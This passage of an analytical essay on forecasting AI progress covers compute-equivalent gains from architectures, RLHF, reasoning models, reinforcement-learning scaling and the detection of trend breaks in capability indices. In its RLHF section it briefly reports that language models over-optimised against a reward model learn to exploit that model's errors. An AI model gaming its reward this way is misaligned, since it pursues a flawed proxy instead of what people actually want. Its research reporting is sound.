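All these gains are measured in FLOPs, but laboratories don't pay by the FLOP. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law at Amazon to models with up to 79 billion parameters. For any given number of FLOPs, the law predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest models in the range studied. But with sparse models, chips spend more time passing data to one another, so a cluster completes fewer useful FLOPs in a day.

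For a cluster of four Nvidia machines running for five days, the best design had intermediate sparsity. Its loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design, which was best when counting only FLOPs. When the team checked its predictions with training runs of up to 250 billion total parameters, ranking the designs by machine time reversed their ranking by FLOPs. So a sevenfold gain in FLOPs may be noticeably smaller in machine time, by an amount that depends on the hardware.

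### What small experiments miss

The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers was about 8-fold at the smallest budgets and about 1,300-fold when the trend lines are extrapolated to 2023. With budgets growing 4.1 times a year, a forecaster who saw only the 8-fold gain and assumed it was constant would have equated the switch to about a year and a half of compute growth, instead of about five years.

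Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab studied this problem more broadly. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a co-author's account of their preprint, describes how they separated advances that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute to show a benefit. They tested several on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cut down to about 165 million parameters. Three scale-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, gave essentially none. It appeared in 2019, when models were too small for memory to matter much, and later became standard in several large models. The team estimated the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

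Their sorting relied partly on published accounts because they ran experiments at only one size and could not measure a slope. The category includes both multi-query attention, which helps large models fit on their chips, and the transformer, which reaches a lower loss for the same FLOPs. Patel and Han similarly argue that much model research has made larger compute budgets usable by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test at 10^19 FLOPs shows little or no benefit from such work, even though the largest runs would fail without it.

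Josephson concludes that access to large amounts of compute gives researchers an advantage. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can run the largest ones. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many of the effects that matter. If so, forecasters outside those laboratories may learn of these effects later than the researchers inside them.

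Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Careful filtering of training data may be an example. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at small compute budgets but loses its advantage at large ones. Patel and Han suspect that their twelvefold gain from data would shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. In the formula, these methods have a β smaller than α.

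The remedy is to measure the slope as well as the gain, which need not take much compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. On their lines, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about sixfold when compute increases a hundredfold, which even a rough experiment should detect. Over the same range, the gain from experts would grow by a factor of about 1.6 on the formula of Tian and colleagues. The looped models' gain would grow by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3, which differences in tuning could easily hide.

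## How should RLHF and test-time compute be classified?

Researchers could compare transformers and mixture of experts with older designs by prediction loss, because both reduce the compute a model needs to learn to predict text. RLHF and test-time compute mostly change how a model uses what it has already learned, so a forecaster needs other, messier evidence to classify them.

### What prediction loss leaves out

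Developers train current language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers measure its loss on that task. The second stage, post-training, includes both RLHF and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. A loss measured before post-training can't reflect its effects. Measuring the loss again afterwards wouldn't help much, because a model trained to give helpful answers usually gets slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

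A simple formula describes the ideal result of such training, if developers also penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. Training multiplies the weight of correct answers by e^5, or about 148, and the model now answers correctly 94% of the time. If it had been correct only once in a thousand attempts, its success rate would rise to 13%. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. This can accurately be described either as a huge improvement or as just a reweighting of what the model could already do.

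OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about this question in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use loss to limit how fast they advance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the various methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. (Perplexity is loss on a different scale.) Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

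Kaplan's main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below are from his charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
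| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

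GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. By a rough calculation, a model improving at that rate would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through better prediction alone. But the rate isn't stable. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, has a loss 0.141 below o3's and a score only 27 points higher, about half as many points per unit of loss. Kaplan adds that a developer can change the measured loss through details such as the training schedule, without affecting how well the model performs after reinforcement learning.

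These figures don't separate the effects of training from those of longer thinking, since o1 and o3 also spend far more computation on each answer than GPT-4o does. They also don't make loss irrelevant. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes chess models pretrained on records of human play and then improved by reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model played after reinforcement learning, and the amount of pretraining data predicted how quickly it improved. The study is evidence about models that go through similar reinforcement learning, whereas Kaplan's examples keep loss the same and change what happens after pretraining. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

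### RLHF and the InstructGPT comparison

The best-known evidence for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They built it in three steps from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text, and whose largest version had 175 billion parameters.

First, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which contractors had written. Next, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to give each answer a score. The scores had to fit the contractors' choices under this rule:

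probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that the first step produced. For the largest model, this last step took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

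This comparison measured how much about 40 contractors liked the answers, mostly to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. GPT-3 often treated a request as text to continue, so it might respond to a question with more questions. InstructGPT usually attempted the task, which probably explains much of its advantage. The comparison did not show that the small model knew more than the large one or could solve harder problems. On some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF made the models worse than GPT-3, though mixing some ordinary text prediction into the last step of training reduced the damage.

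Reading the InstructGPT result as a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100 would require a curve showing how much contractors like the answers of ordinary GPT-3 models as compute grows. If larger models without RLHF hardly get better at following instructions, the curve is nearly flat, and no realistic amount of compute would match InstructGPT. The calculation would then give an enormous gain, but only because pretraining was a poor way to get the behaviour people wanted.

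A later survey by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), covered a broader range of post-training techniques, such as better prompts, access to tools and picking the best of several answers. Most improved a benchmark score by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Each figure applies only to the benchmark used to test that technique, so multiplying the figures together would exaggerate the total gain. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

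OpenAI's loss data suggest that RLHF and test-time compute had a large combined effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The inference is reasonable, though OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the tokenizer changed during the period. The data also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of test-time compute, because reasoning models arrived partway through the period.

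Whether RLHF is a new input worth scaling depends on what more of it buys. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, its quality by the standard of the large one followed

quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

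where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the earlier one). Quality rises until d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, because the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons delay the decline. This looks quite unlike a pretraining scaling law, in which extra compute always helps a little.

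RLHF can be called a paradigm shift because it introduced a new working principle for post-training. A learned model of human judgement replaces text as the training target, so developers can train for qualities that no collection of text defines. RLHF also made language models usable by people with no skill at writing prompts. It can instead be called a refinement because it starts from the same pretrained model, adds very little compute, and eventually does harm if optimisation against the same reward model continues. The second view seems stronger for forecasting capabilities, because RLHF produced a large one-off gain in usefulness but did not give laboratories much reason to spend a hundred times as much on it.

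### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining compute would be needed to match the gain from reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Epoch AI assumed that it was GPT-4o with extra training.

The researchers first collected benchmark scores and estimated training compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve, written here as the logistic function with a limit of 1:

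score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm (base 10) of pretraining compute, and m and k are again the midpoint and the steepness. They then inverted the curve to find the compute that would give the reasoning model's score:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Dividing that compute by what the non-reasoning model actually used gives the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o scores 50% on a test and a reasoning model scores 75%. With k = 1.15, the scores are 0.96 apart on the x scale, a roughly ninefold gain. The table shows how much the gain depends on the steepness of the curve and on how close the reasoning model is to a perfect score.

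| Steepness k | Gain if the reasoning model scores 75% | Gain if it scores 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | about 4,800 |
| 1.15 | 9 | about 360 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 69 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI estimated o1's gain over GPT-4o at about 9. Estimates for other pairs of models, and for two sets of competition mathematics problems, mostly fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate near 10. The extra training probably increased compute by less than 20%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. Because gains multiply, splitting a gain of 10 evenly gives a factor of about 3.2 from each.

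Reasoning models did essentially no better than other models on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. They did little better at writing fiction and at guessing where a photograph was taken, while scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points. One explanation is that mathematics problems give a clearer training signal because a computer can check the answers, but Epoch AI found exceptions to this pattern and was not confident in it.

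Epoch AI listed several weaknesses in its method. Few models had the necessary data, and some might have seen the test questions during training. The pairings were partly guesswork, since o3 might have been based on GPT-4.1. Later models in each family also had better pretraining recipes, so the fitted curve overstated the effect of compute and would tend to understate the gain from reasoning. At the top of the range, the calculation describes training runs that are impossible because there isn't enough text.

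The most fundamental problem is that the gain depends on how much thinking the user pays for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and versions with a larger thinking budget tended to show larger gains. The extra tokens make every answer more expensive, whereas a gain of 10 from a better pretraining recipe costs the user nothing extra.

Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than that from the transformer or mixture of experts, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues have since estimated that the transformer's gain is more than 300-fold at the compute used for leading 2023 models. Epoch AI's comparison therefore no longer looks right, although its estimate is based on benchmarks and theirs is based on loss.

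### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks the even split overstates training's contribution. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought. He based this on Epoch AI's own data on Claude, plotting benchmark scores against the number of tokens in an answer on a logarithmic scale.

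The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding a similar number of percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord took to be the same model before reasoning training, lay slightly below the line. That vertical gap is the gain from reasoning training at the same answer length, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
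|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI's split differs from Ord's partly because Epoch AI counted everything that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained without extended thinking as an effect of training. But even in that mode the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord attributed the benefit of those tokens to longer thinking. The two splits also use different units, since Epoch AI divided a multiple of compute and Ord divided percentage points.

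Ord's accounting seems right about where the points came from, but there is no unique way to divide the credit between training and longer answers, because each makes the other more valuable. On MATH level 5, training alone added 6 points at the old answer length. Using thirty times as many tokens would presumably have added far fewer than 28 points for a model that had not learned to use them.

Longer thinking raises scores at a regular rate but takes much more compute. On MATH level 5, a thirtyfold increase in tokens raised the score by 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, and this rate has to fall as scores approach 100%. The extra compute is also needed again for every long answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses 100 units of compute a year to answer questions. If every answer became thirty times as long, it would use 3,000 units. If users asked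 for long answers to only 5% of their questions, it would use 245. The second case is probably more realistic, because people can save long thinking for problems that justify it.

### Returns to reinforcement-learning compute

Ord was even more pessimistic about the other new input, the compute that laboratories use for reinforcement learning. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, one of accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other of accuracy against test-time compute. The line on the first chart was about half as steep, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improved accuracy only about as much as a threefold increase in test-time compute. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would take ten thousand times as much reinforcement-learning compute. From a similar comparison, he estimated that a tenfold increase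 in pretraining compute gave about the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

Part of Ord's reasoning was that a pretraining run can learn something from every token of text, whereas a mark of right or wrong on a finished answer carries at most one bit of information. The model might generate 10,000 tokens to get that one bit. The problem gets worse during training as answers get longer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. A commenter suggested that longer answers explained the poor returns, but Ord thought they accounted for only a small part of the gap with pretraining.

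Another reply was that Ord's figures describe the first reasoning models but are not a forecast. Test-time compute can feed back into training. A model that finds good answers slowly can supply examples from which its successor learns to answer quickly, so later models may not need to think for as long. The o1 charts also describe one early recipe, and later experiments suggest that the recipe matters a great deal.

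Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study the question, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters solving mathematics problems. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they found that the share of correct answers follows

gain so far = maximum gain × 1 / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B sets the steepness. This is the logistic S-curve again, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. With B = 2, close to the value they found for their best recipe, a model has made 50% of its gain at Cmid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. Eight times the compute brings it to 98%, so almost nothing remains to gain.

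The team fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Such accuracy is rare for S-curves, which are usually hard to extrapolate from early data. It probably helped that the team fitted the curve after the run had gone well beyond its slow start and tested it on problems of the same kind as the training problems.

The ceiling in the formula changed with the training setup. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, while smaller batches of problems did better at first and then fell behind. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the best results of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So each curve flattens, but laboratories can reach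 a higher one in several ways, including better pretraining.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the returns flatten. They fitted two formulas to the training of a 14-billion-parameter model. One was Khatri and colleagues' S-curve. The other was a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which never flattens and which Meta had reported for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When the researchers extended training to almost twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The scores of the model trained on both mathematics and code flattened, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

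Doubling compute is too little to show whether returns follow a straight line or an S-curve, because the line approximates the middle of the curve. A laboratory could therefore see steady returns for some time before its models near a ceiling. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the gains from reasoning vary by task, and it casts doubt on any single exchange rate between reinforcement learning and pretraining, including Ord's.

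### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason or makes it choose better among those it has. They compared a model before and after training on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, and used a language model to group the answers by strategy. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

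That figure is weaker evidence of novelty than it looks, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. The researchers also show mathematically that reweighting existing strategies can produce most of the patterns they observed, including gains on subjects outside the training data.

A second test gave each model 1,024 attempts at each problem. On most of the mathematics benchmarks, training raised the chance of success on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost always failed, training raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

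The distinction between new and reweighted strategies may matter less to a forecaster than it seems. Reweighting alone could turn a model that is useless for finding proofs, because it succeeds once in a million attempts, into an extremely useful one that succeeds once in ten. The distinction does matter for predicting limits. If reinforcement learning mostly raises the odds of things that pretraining has made possible, its ceiling should rise with better pretraining, as it did in the chess experiment and with Khatri and colleagues' larger model.

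### Test-time compute as a shift or a refinement

The case for classifying RLHF and test-time compute as refinements starts from Pachocki's view that other methods harness what a predictor has learned. Reasoning models are still transformers that write one token at a time, and much of what reinforcement learning does to them looks like reweighting. Gains from thinking grow with the logarithm of the compute used, and gains from reinforcement learning level off for any given model and set of problems. Pretraining also turned out to have room for further progress. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* described it as having made little progress since GPT-4, with GPT-4.5 adding one more factor of ten in compute before OpenAI quietly retired it. But according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss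 has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but Anthropic's loss, measured separately, also fell faster in 2026.

The case for a paradigm shift is that laboratories gained two inputs they previously had little reason to scale, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In 2023, developers improved models mainly by pretraining them with more compute or better methods. More thinking time had limited value, although researchers had discussed trading pretraining compute for it before o1. By 2025, developers could make the same pretrained model much more capable through reinforcement learning, and users could get still more capability from longer answers. A forecaster who extrapolated from pretraining loss alone would have expected almost no progress at OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3. Growth in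 capability indices also sped up around the time these models appeared.

On the narrower meanings of "paradigm shift", the evidence for a new working principle is mixed, since the network's mechanism is unchanged and only the way it learns to solve problems is different. The evidence for a change in returns is good, because a new input became worth scaling, whether or not the strategies are new. Reasoning training and test-time compute should be judged together, because neither would have been nearly as useful alone. RLHF uses similar training methods but aims at human approval, which a model can learn to exploit, while reasoning training can often use answers that a computer checks. That difference probably explains much of why laboratories scaled up reasoning training so much further than RLHF.

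A new input that starts small also gives a temporary boost that forecasters can easily mistake for a lasting trend. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The table shows how further increases from DeepSeek's share would change total training compute if pretraining stayed the same.

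| Increase in reinforcement-learning compute | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75% | × 1.0 |
| × 10 | 37.5% | × 1.3 |
| × 100 | 375% | × 4.6 |
| × 1,000 | 3,750% | × 37 |

Leading training budgets have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, the first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes roughly one year of growth, whereas a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take more than three. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes about another year and a half. Even if each tenfold increase kept producing the same gains, progress from scaling reinforcement learning would slow once it took up most of the budget. A laboratory that starts with a larger share of its budget in reinforcement learning than DeepSeek would reach that point sooner.

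## Can a break in the trend line reveal a shift, and how soon?

Outsiders rarely know how a lab divides its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so they usually have to judge an advance by its results. If the advance starts a new curve, public test scores should eventually show a break in the trend. Reasoning models produced such a break, but analysts took more than a year to become confident of it. Meanwhile, another group looked at the same chart and thought the curve was about to flatten.

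### The two lines that forecasters watch

One line is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and choose the values that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a constant for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

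The other line comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the agents usually finish them much faster than a person would. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

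### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that scores how accurately a model's program classifies data.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line with one bend, at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated smoothly, and the most extreme reached infinity on a definite date.

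Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted results not used to fit them. On the ECI, for example, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, measured its errors on later models, added the next model to the data, and repeated the process. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

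The two separate lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data show an acceleration but don't determine the rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such settings. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is little data for finding a break.

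The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, and that the label "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute, and models that write out their reasoning. The three measures are also not independent. FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons.

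The two-line curve sorts models by how developers trained them, so its success is better evidence for a shift in method than a bend at some date would be. But a forecaster in 2024 would have had to guess that this was the right way to sort them. Cross-validation kept later results out of the fitting procedure, but the people who chose the eight curves in 2026 could still see them.

### How many releases it takes

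An invented example shows why the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months, and a new method shortens the doubling time to 4 months. After the change, a record-setting model comes out every two months.

METR's error bars for time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026), so one standard error is about half a doubling. If the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and when the change began, the strength of the evidence for a new slope depends only on the number of releases since then.

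| Releases since the change | Months | Newest horizon compared with the old trend | Expected change in slope, in standard errors | Chance of exceeding two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | × 1.2 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | × 1.3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3 | 6 | × 1.6 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 4 | 8 | × 1.8 | 2.3 | 64% |
| 5 | 10 | × 2.1 | 3.2 | 88% |
| 6 | 12 | × 2.4 | 4.1 | 98% |

After two releases, the newest model is about a third above the old trend, well within the error of a single measurement. The evidence is probably good enough after four or five releases, or eight to ten months. A real forecaster doesn't know exactly what the old trend was or when it changed, which lengthens the wait. Errors that affect all models alike shorten the wait a little, because they move the whole line up or down without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis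 of METR's data, found that errors in the human timings could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

A jump shows up sooner than a change of slope. Under the same assumptions, if a method doubled the horizon at once, the first model would be two standard errors above the trend, and the average of the first three would be about 3.5 standard errors above it.

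A forecaster can detect a break in the trend sooner by accepting more false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and their detector usually caught it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the detector falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some settings. They recommend using it to flag possible breaks for further investigation. The amount of noise mattered most. Raising it from half the ordinary level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

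Formal tests have the same limits. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' judgement about which experiments to run, uses a Chow scan. For every possible break date, the scan fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then picks the date where two lines improve the fit most over a single line. It needs at least three models on each side, so it can't detect a break until the third release after the break. Searching many dates will always turn up some improvement, so the researchers also have to estimate how often chance alone would produce one as large.

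### The delay for reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The first sign of a break came six months later. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original paper of March 2025 reported that the doubling time may have shortened from 7 months to 4 in 2024. But only two of the five record-setting models that METR measured from 2024 were reasoning models, so the change could not yet be tied to them.

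In August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before, and that much larger reinforcement-learning runs had not produced a very large jump.

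Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real data a few months later. It estimated that the rate of progress had risen from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of their twofold threshold. It placed the break in April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that in January 2026, 16 months after o1-preview, she still thought it ambiguous whether the doubling time had really shortened. Epoch AI's strong evidence came in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview.

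The delay seems to be about a year. The worked example implies eight to ten months under ideal conditions, and the figures available in August 2025 were already suggestive. Some of the remaining delay arose because nobody had yet carefully compared the curves. The delay also affected forecasts less than one might expect. Ho and colleagues found that extending the ECI trend from September 2024, which they chose as the worst case, would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

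Part of the early signal in METR's chart may have come from its scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this flat region between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, which could make progress in 2024 look faster than it was. This can't explain the whole acceleration, because horizons kept growing quickly above 30 minutes, where difficulty again rises more steeply with human time, and because the ECI does not use human time.

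### A sigmoid fitted to the same chart

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid (S-curve) to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint, where growth in minutes starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

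They also offered a second model that treats reasoning as a separate technology:

time horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Here base and reasoning are both S-curves that depend on the AI model's release date, and γ1 and γ2 are fitted constants. The reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training. This resembles Foster's succession of S-curves, except that the second technology multiplies the first instead of replacing it. In the fit, the base technology passed its midpoint in November 2024, around the time that reasoning became the main source of growth, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off. Continued growth would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

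Mathematically, a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it flattens. But the simplified product used to prove this can never speed up on a logarithmic chart, because the percentage growth of every S-curve falls throughout its life. METR's doubling time became shorter, and the fitted model can reproduce this only because of the "1 +" in its formula, which lets the reasoning term start out negligible and later dominate.

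The simple sigmoid had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes and METR chose its line to minimise errors in logarithms. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 16 times as much to the total error as a twofold miss on GPT-4. The newest results were also very uncertain. METR's evaluation report estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, so a curve that passes within 5 minutes of such points is mostly fitting noise.

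### Why early results barely constrain the ceiling

METR had already considered a logistic curve and rejected it, partly because the left side of such a curve looks like an exponential. Early on, when P is far below L, the logistic function is approximately

P(t) ≈ L × e^(−km) × e^(kt)

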